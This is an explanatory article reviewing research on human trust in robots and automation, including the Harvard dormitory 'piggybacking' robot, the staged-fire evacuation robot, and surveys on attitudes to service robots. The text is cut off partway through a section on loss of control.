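# Trust between people and machines: why people refuse or accept service and repair from systems they think dangerous

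## What is trust in a machine, and how is it measured?

Research on trust in machines examines how people decide whether to depend on a device they cannot fully check. It draws on psychology, robotics and human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Suppose a woman's powered wheelchair breaks down. The quickest fix is to let a repair robot open the drive unit and replace a worn part. Otherwise, she must wait several days for a human technician. She cannot inspect the robot's work, and if it does the repair badly, the wheelchair may fail while she is crossing a road.

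Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, trace research on trust in machines to Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might play the same role between people and automation as it does between people. The older studies deal with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. Later studies covered robots, and researchers now use the same terms for AI systems. What people say about a machine often differs from what they do with it, so the terms have to distinguish feeling from conduct.

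### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The wheelchair case fits this definition because it involves a goal, an agent that would act on it, doubt about the result, and something to lose. If the broken chair were a spare she never used, trust would hardly matter because she would have little to lose.

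Trustworthiness is how much a machine deserves a person's trust, regardless of how much the person trusts it. For a robot that repairs wheelchairs, it depends on facts such as how often robots of that model leave a wheelchair safe to use. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. A person overtrusts a machine when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See used a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to show the steps that separate reliance from trust. Information and experience produce beliefs about the machine, and those beliefs produce trust, which is an attitude. Trust then produces an intention, which becomes action if circumstances allow. Other factors affect each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch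 it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also matter.

People also cooperate with colleagues they do not trust, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) pointed out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, because a manager would punish any betrayal or because they have no alternative. The woman with the wheelchair might hand it to a robot she thinks poorly of if the technician had retired. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, regardless of whether one can monitor or control that party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. In their model, trust and perceived risk together determine whether a person takes the risk, so the same amount of trust can lead to acceptance when little is at stake and refusal when a great deal is.

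Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined the four standard terms for what people do with automation. Use means voluntarily turning an automated system on or off. Misuse means relying on automation too much. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people who remain in it.

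False alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because when a fault is rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a dangerous fault turns up once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. Designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is will teach operators to ignore the alarm.

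A refusal is disuse only if the machine would have helped. If the repair robot leaves one chair in five with a faulty brake, the woman who waits for the technician has judged the robot correctly. A researcher who counts refusals without measuring how well the machine works cannot distinguish her justified refusal from disuse like that of the paper-mill operators.

### What people judge when they judge a machine

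Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes one person trust another, some of them ten items long, and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trustee wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't know how the company works can damage a protégé's career, and an able and honest one may still put the company's interests ahead of the protégé's.

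People also differ in how readily they trust others in general. Mayer and colleagues called this trait propensity to trust, and expected it to matter most before a person knows anything about the particular trustee.

These ideas came from the study of organisations, and the definition of trust covers only a party that seems to act with volition. Ability applies easily to a repair robot. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, because the woman may attribute them to the robot or to the company that programmed it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, thought that people who curse a machine know at heart that they are dealing with a remote human designer, though the researchers expected that to change as robots became more capable.

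A trust violation is an act or failure of the machine that lowers a person's trust in it. Violations are classified by the same grounds. The violation is one of competence if the person attributes it to a lack of ability, and one of integrity if they attribute it to dishonesty, bad values or a deliberate choice to act against them. Trust repair is whatever the machine says or does afterwards to restore trust, as distinct from repair in the ordinary sense, such as mending the wheelchair.

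### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Most researchers find out whether people trust a robot by asking them. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 experimental papers from 2018 and 2019 and found that most used questionnaires, some validated and others written for the study. Hancock and colleagues had found the same in the decade before, and noted that researchers usually measured trust once, after the interaction. A single questionnaire at the end misses how trust rose or fell during the interaction, and it depends on people's guesses about their own motives.

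*Trust in the Danger Zone* reports a study in which participants considered 24 scenarios where a robot assessed a threat. They rated their confidence in the robot's analysis and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. The two ratings correlated at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But participants only predicted what they would do, so the study did not test whether they would actually follow the robot's recommendation. Trust questionnaires also don't all measure the same thing. A tendency to all-or-none thinking correlated at −0.27 with the scenario ratings, but at only −0.09 with a general scale of trust in robots that the same people filled in.

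Behavioural measures avoid the guesswork. Law and Scheutz sorted them into four kinds:

- Task intervention: researchers count how often the participant takes over from the robot, for instance by clearing objects off a table before the robot reaches them.
- Task delegation: the participant decides who should do a job, as in a study where people faced with an emergency could handle it themselves, leave it to the robot or share it.
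- Behavioural change: researchers watch what people do around a machine that they cannot control, such as how much room a pedestrian leaves in front of a self-driving car.
- Following advice: the participant may take the robot's suggestion or ignore it. In one experiment people walked blind through a maze on a robot's directions, and the measure was how long they kept following after it had become obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle.

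Behaviour alone doesn't show why a person acted. Somebody who takes the wheel from a self-driving car may doubt the car or may enjoy driving. The available tests also mostly measure trust in a machine's competence. Law and Scheutz distinguish performance-based trust, that a robot is capable and reliable, from relation-based trust, that it is sincere and ethical. Many of the experimenters in their survey were interested in relation-based trust, but only one study had a behavioural measure of relation-based trust alone. In that study, the experimenters asked people to tell a robot an embarrassing personal story and give it their login details for a website.

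Researchers have proposed using bodily signals to measure trust in machines but have seldom done so. Hancock and colleagues observed that researchers who study trust between people often use physiological indicators, including measures related to the hormone oxytocin, and urged those who study robots to try them. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggested heart rate and the electrical response of the skin as measures of perceived threat. Of the 21 studies they analysed, nine used questionnaires alone, nine combined questionnaires with behaviour, and three used behaviour alone. Participants can hardly alter their bodily signals to please the experimenter, but the signals are ambiguous, since a heart beats faster from fear, effort or excitement.

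These measures can disagree even when both are valid. If trust is an attitude and reliance comes two steps later in the chain, a person can give a robot a low score on a questionnaire and still follow it, because it is the only guide available or because contradicting it feels rude in front of the experimenter. For this reason, Hancock and colleagues recommended taking both kinds of measurement in the same study.

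### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

The woman with the wheelchair may think the robot is bad at repairs, or she may expect it to hurt her. Only the second is distrust in the strict sense, the expectation that a machine will cause harm. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate attitudes or two points on one scale.

Lee and See plot trust on a single scale against the machine's capability. Well-calibrated trust falls on a diagonal line, and they call everything above the line overtrust and everything below it distrust. An advantage of this scheme is that it needs only one quantity to describe how people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, in workplaces as well as laboratories. Actual refusals often fit this pattern too. The US military sent an armed robot system called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field,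 although it was fully operational. According to Hancock and colleagues, malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and soldiers did not trust it to work properly and safely. Doubt about its competence and fear of injury went together, so a single scale of trust is enough to describe the episode.

However, the single scale counts someone as distrusting an excellent machine if they think very well of it but slightly less well than it deserves. It also puts a person with mixed feelings in the middle, next to someone with no opinion, although the first might keep a hand on the off switch and the second would not bother. McKenna and colleagues cite research in which people reported such ambivalence about more autonomous robots, seeing both benefits and drawbacks. Mayer and colleagues provide a further argument with their example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His subordinates can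 predict his behavior, and they keep bad news from him because they firmly expect harm, which is different from only weakly expecting help.

The case for two attitudes is mostly conceptual, and ambivalence is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because a person may hold opposed beliefs about a machine and still form a single overall attitude from them. A better test would ask people separately how much help and how much harm they expect, then check whether the answers predict different behaviour. Low expectations of help might predict declining a service, for example, while expectations of harm might predict disabling the robot. The distinction matters for the wheelchair repair because evidence of skill should reassure a woman who doubts the robot's workmanship, but not one who thinks it means to injure her.

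### What the pooled studies found

Hancock and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which averages effects across many studies, to find out whether trust in robots depends mainly on the robot, the human or the environment, in which they included the task and the team. They collected 29 empirical studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten papers with correlations and eleven with experimental comparisons met their criteria. For the correlational papers, they averaged the correlation *r*. For the experimental papers, they used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means measured in standard deviations. By the convention they adopted, an *r* of 0.10 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.40 large; for *d* the corresponding values are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80.

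| Factor | Average *r* (studies) | Average *d* (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| – its performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| – its other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

How well the robot works matters most in both the correlations and the experiments. Attributes such as its personality, its human likeness or how near it stands show almost no correlation with trust, but a moderate effect in experiments. The figures for human factors are much less reliable than they look. The *d* of −0.02 rests on two studies, one of which found practically no effect (+0.01) and the other a large negative one (−0.88). The paper attributes the weak result to a shortage of studies. It is also inconsistent about the environment, since the text describes the confidence interval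 for its correlation with trust as including zero, while the table gives it as 0.02 to 0.20.

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with newer literature in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. They kept the three categories and this time found significant influences in all of them, including the human one. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* summarizes the results: robot factors still outweighed human ones, but a person's satisfaction with the interaction also mattered. Timing may help explain why the influence of human traits is hard to detect. *More Than a Feeling* describes an experiment in which people's general propensity to trust correlated at 0.42 with their initial trust in a robot and at 0.40 with their trust in the first trial. By the second trial the correlation had fallen to 0.20 and was no longer significant. Mayer and his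 co-authors predicted roughly this pattern, but the sample was so small that part of the drop could be chance.

McKenna and colleagues examined the vulnerability in the definition of trust by classifying studies according to what participants stood to lose. They screened 5,309 abstracts from 2011 to mid-2020 and kept 21 studies with 36 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, a corrected form of *d*. On average, the robot designs and conditions that researchers tested raised trust by 0.36, or by 0.33 without four outlying results. The average was 0.49 when people depended on a robot of uncertain competence, about 0.26 both when the robot asked for personal information and when people played games for money, and 0.13 when people worked close to a large, heavy robot.

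The data are too weak to treat that last number, 0.13, as a measure of how physical danger damages trust, although the paper leans that way when it concludes that the risk of harm makes trust hard to build. The four categories did not differ significantly from one another (*p* = 0.53), and the 0.13 is based on three effect sizes and has a standard error of 0.29, more than twice its size. One of the three effect sizes comes from a study of whether students would let a robot into a dormitory, which the paper's own description places under requests for sensitive information. The four outliers removed from the analysis included the two most negative results in the collection. Both came from experiments with a large home-assistance robot, so removing them raised the average for the category that concerns danger.

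A more basic difficulty is that the effect sizes measure only how a change in the robot's design or the conditions affects trust among people who have already agreed to work beside it. They compare, for example, two ways of steering around a person, or a more and a less surprising choice of items for recycling. They do not compare a safe robot with a dangerous one, and they leave out anyone who would have refused to enter the room.

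Experimenters have good reasons for keeping danger out of their studies. Safety guidelines for studies with a risk of collision call for a fail-safe or an operator who can take control, and McKenna and colleagues suspect that the extra staff and protocols lead researchers to choose safer topics. The field is also small. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 338 studies and 2,185 effect sizes on trust between people.

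The averages may miss how trust changes when people believe a failure will have real consequences, as one experiment in the survey by Law and Scheutz suggests. Pedersen and colleagues put people in a simulator of a self-driving car, where they could take over the driving, and used a small electric shock as the penalty for a crash. The car drove the same way for every participant. People who believed that a crash would have a real consequence took control more often, and they told the researchers they did so because they did not trust the car.

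## Do people refuse machines they believe are dangerous?

In the best-known experiments, people who said they were afraid of a robot, or had just watched it fail, often went along with it anyway. But the samples are small, and the experimenters rarely asked about danger before participants made their choice. To test whether people refuse machines they believe are dangerous, a researcher has to find people who hold that belief, give them a real chance to refuse, and watch what they do, and few experiments do all three.

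### A robot at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a robot at the locked doors of two student houses at Harvard University in March 2016 and had it ask passers-by for help. Piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secure door with that person's consent. Signs at every entrance discouraged the practice, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way. The university had also received several bomb threats in the previous four years.

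The robot was a Turtlebot, a wheeled research machine with a camera. A hidden operator drove it and chose its phrases. When somebody approached the door, it asked in a synthesised male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" It could not get through unless the person held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair access. In some trials it stood inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and added that it was making a delivery. The 108 participants met the robot in 72 trials, alone or in groups of two to five.

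| What the robot asked for | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, undisguised | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who met the undisguised robot alone refused to let it in. People were more likely to let the robot in when they were in a group (*p* = 0.024) or when it was disguised as a delivery robot (*p* = 0.001).

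Booth and colleagues had also expected security worries to make people more willing to let the robot out than to let it in. People did let it out more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people were equally likely to help in both cases. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. Three of 16 people let the robot in, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to 46 per cent, which includes the 40 per cent who let it out.

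In 15 of the 72 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, either while dealing with it or in an interview afterwards. Booth and colleagues report that these participants did not seem to be joking. They still helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups), while participants helped in 29 of the other 57 trials. People who mentioned a bomb therefore helped more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

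The bomb result depends heavily on the interviews. A student who has just let a strange robot into her building may first think of bombs when a researcher asks about her concerns. According to the paper's methods section, interviewers asked helpers what concerns or hesitations they had had, but asked refusers why they had not let the robot through. Helpers could therefore list several fears, while refusers could give a single reason, such as not knowing what the robot was for. The results section instead describes one set of questions for everybody, so it is unclear how much the wording differed in practice. In 18 trials, people declined the interview, and any fears they had may be missing from the count.

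The 15 trials also come from all three versions of the experiment, including the one in which the robot asked to leave, when it would be sensible to help a possible bomb out of one's home. The paper doesn't report how many of the 15 belong to that version, but residents helped the robot in only five exit trials. In at least eight of the 13 trials that ended in help, then, they must have let in a robot that they later described as a possible bomb. Nobody knows how many of them thought it might be a bomb before they opened the door, or how seriously they took the idea.

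Booth and colleagues define overtrust as the belief that a robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk, and they count every time someone let a robot in as a case of it. But someone who let the robot in despite suspecting a bomb complied without holding that belief, and counting her as overtrusting hides the difference between her attitude and her behaviour. Across the whole sample, participants' ratings of their trust in autonomous systems correlated at 0.38 with helping. They gave those ratings after the encounter, though, and someone who has just helped a robot may rate machines more highly to be consistent with what she did.

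Booth and colleagues suggest that people let in a robot that might have been a bomb because of diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes that somebody else will deal with the danger. They think guards and staff in a student house make this more likely. Refusing may also have seemed rude. One woman admitted that she let the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. A member of one group asked the undisguised robot whether it had a swipe card. The robot just repeated its request, and the group let it in.

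People may be just as lax with human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory experiment had no human stranger at the door for comparison, so it cannot show whether the students were more lenient towards a robot.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

A robot can also be dangerous because it is bad at a job that someone's life depends on. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and four colleagues tested whether people would follow such a robot out of a burning building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. It guided some volunteers competently,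 but with others it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

The volunteers, who did not know an emergency was coming, then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with two white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had used to enter. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

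Robinette had expected the robot's earlier failure to discourage people from following it. The team then tried worse failures on small numbers of people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists these as a broken robot, an immobilised robot and incorrect guidance. In some trials the robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In the most extreme test, the robot pointed during the emergency towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had entered, and some followed the robot's directions towards the room.

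All of the first 26 volunteers followed the robot. Another 16 took part in the follow-up tests, where five saw the immobilised robot and six received the incorrect guidance, which leaves five for the broken robot. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more, and three left by the marked emergency exit. The five who did not follow it must have been in the follow-up tests. So when the failures became bad enough, nearly a third of people did not follow the robot's instructions, though that proportion is very rough because it comes from 16 people in three different conditions.

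These participants probably did not believe the robot was dangerous. According to Wagner's summary, they gave the emergency low scores for realism, focused on the robot, seldom noticed the exit sign, and said they trusted the robot. Their behaviour therefore matched their stated attitude, but they failed to lower their trust after the robot got lost, which is a calibration problem. Their behaviour was also somewhat reasonable, because the smoke was in the hallway they had come in by and the robot pointed away from it, towards the back of the building. The dark room is a better test of overtrust because the instruction itself looked wrong, but only six people took part in it.

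### Why online participants stopped following

Mostly the same researchers had already found the opposite in simulations. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to find their way out of a virtual maze-like building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a poor one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or led the participant to a corner and stopped. An earlier paper on the same work, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), gives the results in more detail.

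In the first version, participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 a round, which shrank the longer they took. Trust fell sharply after a poor performance, with 53 per cent of people reporting less of it, but 42 of the 60 who had seen a poor robot chose it again. Of those 42, 20 did not say that they trusted it, so a researcher who saw only their choices would have credited them with trust they did not report. Robinette and colleagues found that the most common reason this group gave in their comments was curiosity, and that others thought a bad guide was better than none.

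The second version replaced the money with a simulated emergency in which participants "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Trust fell by about as much as before, but this time about half of those who had seen the robot perform poorly declined to use it again. Only 12 per cent of participants now chose a robot they did not report trusting.

A later simulation resembled the staged fire more closely. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a virtual robot lead participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about equally far away. Only 24 per cent of those who had been led on the detour followed the robot.

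| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Online maze, cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Online maze, simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | about half of 60 |
| Online office, simulated fire | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Real building, staged fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The small sample in the staged fire cannot explain the contrast. If half of all people would follow a robot that had just got lost, the chance that all 13 would do so is about 1 in 8,000. Something about the real building must have changed how people behaved.

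One possible explanation for the difference is how visible the exit sign was. The online participants had a clearly displayed exit sign in front of them. Across all the conditions of that experiment, which also tested apologies and other messages, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit. In the real building, few people noticed the sign, so most may not have known they had an alternative to following the robot.

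Just before the alarm, Robinette and colleagues also asked the online participants whether the robot had done a good job of guiding them. After the direct route, 98 per cent said yes, but only 36 per cent did after the detour. Having just said that the robot had guided them badly, participants may have been readier to act on its failure. In the staged fire, participants read an unrelated article between the robot's mistake and the alarm.

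The experience of the emergency itself may also have affected how people responded. The researchers quoted by Georgia Tech Research Institute thought the robot might have become an "authority figure" under time pressure, and Wagner warns that virtual tests may not capture the visceral side of an emergency. Someone who opens a door onto smoke may follow whatever is lit up and pointing, rather than calmly compare two exits as they could at a keyboard at home. This explanation is plausible, but the online and physical experiments differed in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

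### Odd requests from a faulty robot

The gap between opinion and behaviour also appears in calmer surroundings. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) introduced participants to a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking them to throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. People who met the faulty robot rated its reliability and trustworthiness significantly differently from those who met the working one, but the faults did not substantially affect whether they did as it asked. Their compliance depended on the kind of task, in particular whether they could undo its effects.

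This resembles the maze with the cash bonus, where people also rated a robot lower but kept using it. However, finding no effect of the faults on compliance does not prove there was none, because a modest drop could easily go undetected. A faulty home robot is also not the same as a dangerous one. The orange juice threatens the plant, not the participant, and someone who thinks the robot is confused may pour the juice to be polite or because she finds it funny, without having to overcome any fear.

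*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* (Kannan, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simplified version of the experiment, run by students at Carnegie Mellon University. (The 2018 date appears to come from a conference template, since the paper mentions a local rise in COVID cases.) A hidden operator controlled a robot called Fetch, which brought participants soap, a water bottle and an apple, and then pointed to where each should go. In the faulty condition, it brought the wrong objects and gave obviously wrong directions, such as putting the soap in the fridge. People complied about equally often whether or not the robot was faulty, but those with a faultier robot hesitated more, especially over throwing a full bottle of dish soap in the bin.

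The study is far too small to confirm the original result. Its reported group averages fall on whole numbers or thirds, which suggests about three people in each group. Still, it usefully records that participants who hesitated often looked to the experimenters for confirmation before they carried out a risky task.

### Were participants relying on the experimenter?

That glance towards the experimenter suggests the main objection to this research, which is that participants may obey a bad robot in a laboratory because they assume the researchers will not let them come to harm. On this view, the volunteers in the staged fire had no need to judge the robot, because they were in a university building for a study they had signed up for and could assume that following it was safe and probably what the researchers wanted. The low scores for realism support this reading.

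The dormitory experiment is less open to the objection, because the participants did not know they were in a study. They had no contact with the experimenters before they met the robot, and Booth and colleagues excluded about ten people who had already heard about it. Most groups still let the undisguised robot in. But the students had other people to rely on, including the security guard assigned to each house. One student who met the robot ran to the guard for help, and the guard, who knew about the study, let both of them in.

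The online results also count against a simple form of the objection. Nothing in the simulation could hurt the Mechanical Turk workers, yet about half of them or more abandoned a robot that had failed in an emergency. Knowing they are safe is evidently not enough to make people follow a bad guide. A defender of the objection can answer that the online participants were trying to win a game, and that dropping a poor guide was good play. They also had no researcher nearby to please. The objection is therefore most convincing in a narrower form, that a researcher's presence and the lack of a believable threat together produce obedience.

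If participants were trusting the university more than the robot, the results would still matter outside the laboratory, because people there also meet machines provided by organisations. A patient may assume that a hospital has checked its robots, much as a volunteer assumes that a university has. She could then reasonably accept help from a machine she fears, because she is relying on the hospital. The experiments would be misleading only about situations where no such organisation is responsible for the machine, or where people no longer believe that the organisation would protect them.

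A good test would place the same robot in the same building with and without a trustworthy organisation behind it, and would record people's fears before they decided. The Robot Grub disguise comes closest because it made the robot appear to belong to an organisation, but it also gave the robot a purpose and a box of cookies, so the organisation's effect can't be isolated.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation in which a crowd of animated people moved one way and the robot directed the participant another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation. The study did not repeat the staged fire, and no full-scale replication of that experiment or the dormitory experiment seems to have appeared between 2020 and 2026.

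### When fear does lead to refusal

People are more likely to refuse a machine when they think its mistakes will hurt them. In the maze experiments, where only a bonus was at stake, 15 per cent of participants turned down the robot in the first round, before they had seen it do anything. In the simulated emergency, 30 per cent did. Many participants explained that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The comparison is imperfect, because the emergency robot also had arms and different signs, but it agrees with Pedersen's driving simulator result, where the threat of an electric shock made people take the wheel more often.

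To refuse a machine, people also need an alternative. One student at the dormitory heard the robot's request, backed slowly away and went in by another door about 20 metres across the courtyard. Refusing took even less effort for most of the students who met the robot alone, since they only had to walk past. Someone in a smoke-filled corridor who has not noticed the exit sign has no comparable option, even if they have a low opinion of the robot.

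A third influence is whether the robot has an obvious reason to be there. Students who met the undisguised robot said they could not work out why it was there, and some gave this as their reason for leaving it outside. Nobody gave that reason with the delivery robot, because almost everyone believed it was bringing cookies. The disguise did not make the robot any safer, since it had the same camera and hidden operator, and its box could have held anything. Refusing a machine because it seems strange therefore offers little protection against someone who disguises it.

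People seem to give less weight to a robot's past mistakes than to signs of danger in what it is asking them to do now. In the staged fire, all the participants still followed a robot that had lost its way a few minutes earlier, and they began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The experiment by Salem and colleagues fits this pattern, since it mattered there whether an action could be undone. A person who has forgotten or excused a robot's earlier mistakes can still see that she is about to destroy something. The online office is an exception, since one detour was enough to put most people off, but those participants had just answered a question about how well the robot had guided them.

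People may be less likely to refuse a machine when they are in a group. Groups let in the undisguised robot more than three times as often as individuals did. Booth and colleagues suspect that people in groups suppressed their doubts or felt reassured by the others. Most groups did not openly discuss whether to help.

For the woman with the wheelchair, some of these influences favour refusal. She is alone with the robot, she would be the one on the road if the brakes failed, and she may not discover a bad repair in time to undo it. Other influences favour acceptance, because the robot has an obvious job to do, it probably arrives with a company's name on it, and the human technician is several days away.

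## Why do people turn down treatment, care or transport from machines?

People refuse machines for several reasons, and evidence that addresses one may not address another. A good safety record should reassure a passenger who expects a self-driving car to crash, but it won't reassure one who expects somebody to hack the car, because a car can have a spotless record until the day it is attacked. To isolate a reason, a researcher has to change one thing about a machine, or about how people understand it, and keep everything else the same. For some of these reasons, nobody has quite managed this, and the evidence comes mostly from polls.

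### Fear of injury and fear of hacking

Fear of being hurt is the reason best supported by how people behave. In Pedersen's driving simulator and Robinette's online mazes, people took over from the machine or turned it down more often when its failure would be worse for them.

Surveys disagree about which danger worries people most. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports a study of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries. Hexagon, which sells measurement technology to industry, paid for the study and did not explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents. When asked what worried them about the growing use of robots at work, 51 per cent of adults chose hacking or misuse, 41 per cent chose malfunction or physical harm, and 41 per cent chose job losses. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle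 Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers mentioned malfunction more than any other concern, at every level of automation. The road-safety foundation's survey used a random sample designed to represent the US population.

The two results may not conflict, because the questions were about different machines. Hexagon's answer option also combined hacking with misuse and referred to data and systems at risk. An office worker who worries that a robot's camera will leak customer records would choose that option without expecting anyone to be hurt. The survey therefore doesn't show that people fear an attack by a hacked robot more than an accident with a faulty one.

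Comfort also depends on where the robot works. In Hexagon's survey, 63 per cent of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, 46 per cent with robots in the home and 39 per cent with robots in classrooms. In a separate US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, reported by Semafor, most people accepted robots in a grocery's stock room or loading dock, but only 39 per cent accepted them at the self-checkout. People may have been thinking about how likely they were to meet the robot. They were evidently not ranking places by how badly a robot there could hurt someone, because factory robots are often the heaviest and strongest of these machines.

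### What people think the machine is for

People can object to a machine that does them no harm. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (2013), Chen, King and colleagues had 56 students lie one at a time in a hospital bed in a mock ward. A robot called Cody wiped a towel-covered hand up and down each student's forearm. The students knew Cody was a robotic nurse but not that it would touch them. It made the same movement for everybody and pressed with an average force of 2.4 newtons, about the weight of a 250-gram object.

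Only the robot's words differed. It told half the students that it was going to clean them, or had just done so. It comforted the other half by saying, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Ten of the 28 students in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group (*p* = 0.004). On a seven-point scale, students rated the cleaning touch as slightly necessary (4.8) and the comforting touch as slightly unnecessary (2.9). Fear does not seem to explain the difference, since both groups rated their fear low (2.0 for cleaning and 2.4 for comfort).

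However, the cleaning script explained why the robot was touching the student, while the comforting script never mentioned the touch. Students in the comfort group may have objected to an unexplained touch, and they did report somewhat more confusion about it (3.8 against 3.0, *p* = 0.08). The experiment is good evidence that people want a reason for a machine to touch them, but weaker evidence that they dislike comfort from a machine.

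All 56 students let the robot touch them again in a second trial, including those who had just said they would rather it hadn't touched them. The students were healthy, most studied engineering, and two experimenters were in the room, one of whom could stop the robot. A patient alone on a ward might be less tolerant. Charles Kemp, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that designers had concentrated on making robots safe and effective, and would also have to think about how people interpret a robot's intentions.

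### Loss of control

The same experiment tested whether people minded the touch less when they knew it was coming. The robot spoke to half the students before it touched them and to the other half afterwards. Chen and colleagues expected the warning to help, but the warned students were more agitated (*p* = 0.002) and more inclined to wish that the robot had not touched them. On average, both groups felt equally in control. The researchers suspect that the robot's voice startled people. The warning also didn't give the students a choice, since nobody invited them to decline.

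Surveys give more support to the idea that people want control. Yoganathan, Osburg and colleagues (2025), in *Societal attitudes toward service robots*, used five datasets with 89,541 records between them. Most are interviews that the European Commission conducted with 82,453 people in 29 countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017, though 4,696 are online reviews of hotels that use robots. The interviewees said how far they agreed that robots help people, do jobs that are hard or dangerous for people, steal jobs and need careful management. The researchers then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Four groups emerged, and the same four appeared in every wave:

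| | Sees little risk | Sees much risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees much benefit** | Positive | Ambivalent |
| **Sees little benefit** | Indifferent | Negative |

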